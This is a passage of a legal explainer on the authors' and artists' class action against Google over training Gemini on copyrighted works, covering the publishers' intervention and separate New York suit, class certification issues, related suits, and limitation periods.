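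There is no public sign that she has moved or confirmed the trial date, so it is unclear whether it still stands. A class trial on that day looks almost impossible. Even if she had certified a class on 7 December 2026, the losing side would have had until 21 December to request an appeal, and class members would still have needed notice and time to opt out. A trial of the eight plaintiffs' own claims would be simpler, but the stay has interrupted preparation for that too. The next known hearing, on the textbook authors' request to join the case, is on 6 January 2027, thirteen days before the scheduled trial.

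## What is happening to publishers and other rightsholders?

The eight named plaintiffs are writers and artists, but the classes they propose would also include publishers, photo agencies and other companies that own qualifying copyrights. Some of these owners have tried to join the case, and others have sued Google separately. Both responses are relevant to two conditions of Rule 23: whether the eight can adequately represent the other class members, and whether a class action is superior to separate suits.

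### Two publishers ask to join the case

On 15 January 2026, the textbook publisher Cengage and the general publisher Hachette asked to intervene in the case as representatives of all publishers. The two sides had finished their certification briefs about two weeks earlier. The Association of American Publishers' *Publishers Move to Intervene in Class Action Suit Against Google* explains that the proposed class included publishers, and that Google was citing the resulting complications as a reason to refuse certification. The two companies named ten sample books, including Scott Turow's *Innocent* and N.K. Jemisin's *The Fifth Season*.

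Under Rule 24, an outsider has a right to intervene in a case if it asks in time, has a significant interest that the outcome could harm, and cannot rely on the existing parties to protect that interest. A judge may also let an outsider without this right intervene if its claim shares a question of law or fact with the case.

Google said the publishers were years too late, because every version of the class since July 2023 had included them and the deadline for adding parties had passed in December 2024. Google also accused them of enlarging the case by suing over books that it had downloaded but never used for training. It said Magistrate Judge van Keulen had already ruled that such books were outside the case. If so, the word "downloaded" in the definition of the Books Class may add very little.

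In their *Reply ISO Motion to Intervene* (2026), Cengage and Hachette answered that they had no clear reason to join until the case reached class certification. They had waited for the briefing to end because plaintiffs often revise their class definitions during it. This explains why they stayed out in 2023, but is a weaker excuse for waiting three months after the October motion, when they could already see that the Books Class included legal owners.

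Judge Lee was sceptical at the February hearing. When she asked about the delay, the publishers' lawyer, Jeff Gould, said they had been "awaiting a transition point in the case," Courthouse News Service reported. Google (2026) later quoted more of the exchange, in which Gould conceded that without a class, the case probably wasn't "the lane for publishers," and the judge told him it sounded like "you're hedging your bets again." Joseph Saveri, representing the writers and artists, said that authors already represented copyright owners adequately and that adding publishers might cause delay.

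Judge Lee had not ruled on the request by 10 July 2026, when Hachette and Cengage filed a new proposed class action against Google in New York. They then asked to withdraw from the California case, and Google wanted them to pay what it had spent opposing them. In August, the judge let them withdraw and denied Google its fees. But she criticised them for suing "3,000 miles away," calling this "a tactic that will surely duplicate efforts and waste judicial and party resources," as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies attorneys' fee to Google*.

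Google's objection to the new suit is a little awkward, because it told the publishers in January that they could file their own case at any time. But it did not suggest that they start a second class action in another court.

### The publishers' case in New York

Three more plaintiffs joined Hachette and Cengage in New York: Elsevier, which publishes scientific journals such as *The Lancet*, Scott Turow, and S.C.R.I.B.E., the company that owns Turow's copyrights. Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) makes four claims:

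1. Google copied books and articles that it held for Google Books and other services.
2. It copied more works by downloading text scraped from the web.
3. It copied the works again to train Gemini and earlier models.
4. It removed or altered copyright notices and similar information, in violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

Publishers and authors gave Google digital copies so that people could search books in Google Books, buy e-books from Google Play Books and find journal articles through Google Scholar. The plaintiffs say that none of these arrangements allowed AI training and that Google secretly used the files to train early versions of Gemini.

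The complaint quotes several internal Google documents. One called using publishers' books from Play Books "highly problematic for Google" and mentioned "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines." Another said publishers might sue or withdraw their books from the store. The complaint also quotes Gemini's lead engineer as saying, "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess."

These statements are some of the most damaging public evidence of Google's state of mind, and they could help prove wilful infringement. But the plaintiffs chose the excerpts, and an employee who warns of a legal risk is not admitting that the company broke the law. The warnings are also about Play Books, so they are weaker evidence that Google trained on Scholar articles or scanned library books.

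Cader (2026), in *Publishers File Novel, Winnable AI Suit*, wrote that such copying would be clear infringement beyond any conceivable fair use defence. That is too confident, because fair use does not require a licence. If Google exceeded the limits of a contract, it cannot use that contract as a licence, but it could still argue fair use. The publishers' position would be strongest if the court assessed the copying separately from the training, as Judge Alsup did and Judge Chhabria did not.

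For the second claim, the publishers focus on the C4 dataset. They say it contains text from b-ok.org, a former Z-Library address, and from at least 27 other sites that the US government has identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits. It also contains text from Scribd, a subscription library. The publishers treat each download as an infringement even if Google never trained on the book, so their claim would cover the books that van Keulen reportedly excluded in California.

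The publishers also say more about competition from AI than the writers and artists have publicly. The publishers allege that Gemini can produce a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for 39 cents. If they can show that such books take sales from human authors, they will have the kind of market-dilution evidence that Judge Chhabria found missing in *Kadrey*.

### Will the New York case move to California?

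Google wants to transfer *Hachette v. Google* to the Northern District of California under the first-filed rule, which says that the court that received the earlier of two overlapping suits should normally hear both. Google says in its *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (2026) that the publishers and their authors belong to the class proposed in California, and that the two suits divide claims over some of Steve Almond's books. It also says that the key engineers and evidence are in California, and that some plaintiffs signed agreements requiring them to sue there.

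The publishers reply that New York is the historic centre of American publishing, that Google has AI staff there, and that some of their claims fall outside the California class. Journal articles are one example, since the Books Class covers only works with an ISBN.

Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on 8 October 2026 and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). There is no public sign that she has ruled since.

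Google seems to have the better argument. When Cengage and Hachette tried to join the California case, they told Judge Lee that a substantial part of the events behind their claims had happened in her district. They have also accepted California as the venue for a similar suit against Meta, which a judge transferred from New York in September. PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned* (2026) reports that they asked for the case to go to Judge Chhabria, with Meta's agreement. He ruled on 22 October that their suit was related to *Kadrey*, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026).

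Where the case is heard could affect the result as well as the cost. A New York judge must follow the Second Circuit, which counted lost licence fees as market harm in *Texaco*. If the case moved, it would probably go to Judge Lee, who follows the Ninth Circuit.

### Can authors represent publishers?

A publisher and its author can both have a claim against Google over the same book, the publisher as legal owner and the author as beneficial owner. Jessica Stitt, Cengage's anti-piracy manager, said in a declaration that the company's standard contracts either transfer the copyright to it or give it an exclusive licence for as long as the copyright lasts. N. Gregory Mankiw, whose name is on the copyright registration for *Principles of Economics*, agreed to let Cengage sue over the book.

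Mankiw and Cengage would both want to prove infringement and win as large an award as possible. But they would have competing interests in how to divide it, because the law allows only one statutory award per work in a lawsuit. Cengage and Hachette cited this division as a reason to include publishers in the case. They also said that their large catalogues gave them a different view of market harm, and that they had contracts with Google Books to protect.

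The adequacy condition requires a judge to ask whether the named plaintiffs or their lawyers have serious conflicts with other class members, and whether they will pursue the case vigorously. The leading example of a serious conflict is *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), in which the Supreme Court rejected a settlement for people exposed to asbestos. Those already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while those still healthy needed money to remain for later. The same representatives had negotiated for both groups.

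A disagreement between an author and a publisher over how to split a $3,000 award is a smaller problem than the conflict in *Amchem*. They can settle it after Google has lost, with a neutral person deciding if necessary, as in the *Bartz* settlement. The conflict would be more like *Amchem* if Almond and the other writers negotiated a settlement that fixed the publishers' share without any publisher involved.

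Publishers and authors may find disagreements about future licences harder to resolve. A publisher with thousands of titles might accept annual payments from Google, while one of its novelists might want to keep her books out of Gemini. Many contracts between them predate generative AI, so they may also disagree about who has the right to license a book for training.

In trying to join the case, the publishers had to suggest that the existing plaintiffs might not represent them adequately, which gave Google another argument against the class. Google opposed the publishers by relying on a presumption that parties with the same ultimate goal represent each other adequately. That will make it harder for Google to portray authors and publishers as natural opponents, though Google hasn't contradicted itself, because the presumption comes from Rule 24 and class certification has its own test.

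Judge Lee could address a conflict by creating a subclass for publishers, but a publisher would have to represent it, and the two that volunteered have left.

### Textbook authors want their own subclass

On 28 September 2026, seven textbook authors asked to intervene and lead a subclass. They include Zvi Bodie, who writes about investing, and Kenneth Saladin, who writes about anatomy. Both sides responded on 19 October, in docket entries 504 and 505.

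In docket entry 504, the lead lawyers for the writers and artists did not object to the textbook authors filing their own complaint and having Judge Lee treat it as related. But they opposed any change to the order that put them in charge, PayAuthors reported. They called the request untimely and said the textbook authors had not shown a conflict with the existing plaintiffs. In docket entry 505, Google opposed intervention entirely and called the request "too little, too late."

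The textbook authors made their request seven months after the certification hearing, even later than the publishers. Their point about representation is reasonable, since none of the eight claims to write textbooks. The lead lawyers answer that textbook authors are already in the Books Class as beneficial owners, but that may not be true of all of them, because the Copyright Act lets a publisher commission an instructional text as a work made for hire. A separate subclass would not solve that problem, and the need to check for work-for-hire agreements supports Google's argument that ownership requires individual proof.

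The lawyers also have a financial interest in these disputes, because those who lead a successful class action can ask for a share of the award. Google accused the publishers' lawyers of wanting such a share and noted that Judge Alsup had criticised them for inserting themselves into *Bartz*. The current lead lawyers have the same financial reason to resist newcomers.

Judge Lee will hear the textbook authors' request on 6 January 2027.

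### EVOX and John Carreyrou

EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Google on 9 July 2026 over 1,276,595 images. It says Google downloaded 219,653 of them from EVOX's private servers. It also says Google had a licence for 1,040,934 others but broke its terms, including by using those images to train the image generator Nano Banana Pro.

Only 16,008 of the images, about one percent, were in LAION-400M, the dataset that overlaps with the writers' and artists' case. EVOX Productions' *Opposition to Administrative Motion to Relate* (2026) argued that the two suits were therefore too different to go to the same judge. Judge Lee disagreed and took the case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee relates EVOX Productions' suit v. Google*. Relating the suits doesn't merge them or make EVOX depend on the class.

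John Carreyrou, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist, and other writers tried to sue several AI companies together. In February 2026, Google asked the court to remove it from the suit, arguing that the writers could not sue the companies together just because each had allegedly infringed the same copyrights (Bloomberg Law, *Google Urges Court to Remove It From Authors' AI Copyright Suit*, 2026). A California federal judge agreed that the writers must bring separate suits against Google, Anthropic, Apple, Perplexity AI, Nvidia and xAI (Law360, *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*).

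### Do these suits show that a class action is unnecessary?

Google says the publishers' New York suit proves that rightsholders have a "realistic alternative" to a class action. Google takes the phrase from *Valentino v. Carter-Wallace*, in which the Ninth Circuit set aside a class of people who had taken an epilepsy drug, partly because nobody had shown why a class action was better than other ways of deciding their claims.

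Rule 23(b)(3) lists four things for a judge to consider when deciding superiority:

- how much class members want to control their own suits;
- what suits they have already started;
- whether it is desirable to concentrate the claims in one court;
- how difficult the class action would be to manage.

The first two give Google some support. EVOX evidently wants to run its own case and has already started it. But *Hachette v. Google* is also a proposed class action, so it is poor evidence that individual suits are realistic. If anything, it suggests that even large publishers see advantages in suing as a group.

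EVOX also differs from most members of the proposed classes in how much it could recover. If each of its images counted as a separate work and qualified for statutory damages, the minimum award would be about $957 million. For an illustrator with twelve registered drawings, the minimum would be $9,000. EVOX can easily justify hiring lawyers and experts, but the illustrator probably cannot. *Valentino* is a weak comparison for the same reason, because some of the people suing over the epilepsy drug had suffered severe illnesses and could seek large sums individually.

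The plaintiffs' argument about cost fits better with *Wolin v. Jaguar Land Rover* (2010), a case about cars that wore out their tyres too quickly. The Ninth Circuit said in that case that the first consideration favours a class action when suing alone would cost far more than an individual could recover. The argument is more persuasive now that Carreyrou's suit has been split, because six writers who wanted to share the cost of suing six companies may have to pay for six cases.

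If the judge certifies a class for damages, EVOX and Hachette can leave it and sue separately, and people who could never afford their own suits can stay. Google's stronger argument against the superiority of a class action is probably that disputes about licences and ownership could still make the case hard to manage.

### What an author outside the case should know

Authors who are not named plaintiffs don't have to do anything to belong to the proposed class. They can't opt out yet because Judge Lee hasn't certified a class. If she certified one for damages, authors who stayed in would share in any award but would normally lose their own claims if Google won. Authors who opted out could sue Google separately but would have no right to any award to the class.

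A copyright owner has three years to sue under 17 U.S.C. 507(b), and the Ninth Circuit generally starts counting when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have. Each new act of infringement starts its own three-year period, as the Supreme Court explained in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), so the deadline to sue over copying a novel to train LaMDA could pass before the deadline to sue over copying it again to train a newer Gemini model.

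Suppose a novelist learned on 11 January 2023 that Google had copied her book, and every version of the class since the first suit that July has included her. She had used six months of the three years allowed for suing when that suit paused the deadline under *American Pipe*. If Judge Lee refused certification on 1 March 2027, she would have two and a half years left, until about 1 September 2029, to file her own suit. She could not safely wait for an appeal by the named plaintiffs to be decided, because several federal appeals courts have held that the pause does not continue during an appeal.

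If the five-year registration limit that the plaintiffs added in October 2025 excluded an author, Google could argue that her time to sue started running again then. The pause may also not apply to claims that were never part of the case, such as claims over the removal of copyright notices.

*China Agritech* limits the pause to individual suits, so the novelist in the example could not use it to start another class action. Her deadline for starting one would have passed in January 2026.

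This may explain why the publishers sued when they did. They filed *Hachette v. Google* on 10 July 2026, one day before the third anniversary of the first suit against Google. That suit was widely publicized, so Google could argue that copyright owners should have known about the alleged copying from then on. If that is right, the publishers filed their class action just in time. This explanation is only an inference from the dates. The same argument could matter to the textbook authors, who first came forward in late September. If they filed their own class action, as the lead lawyers suggested, Google could say that they were too late to sue as a class over the older models.
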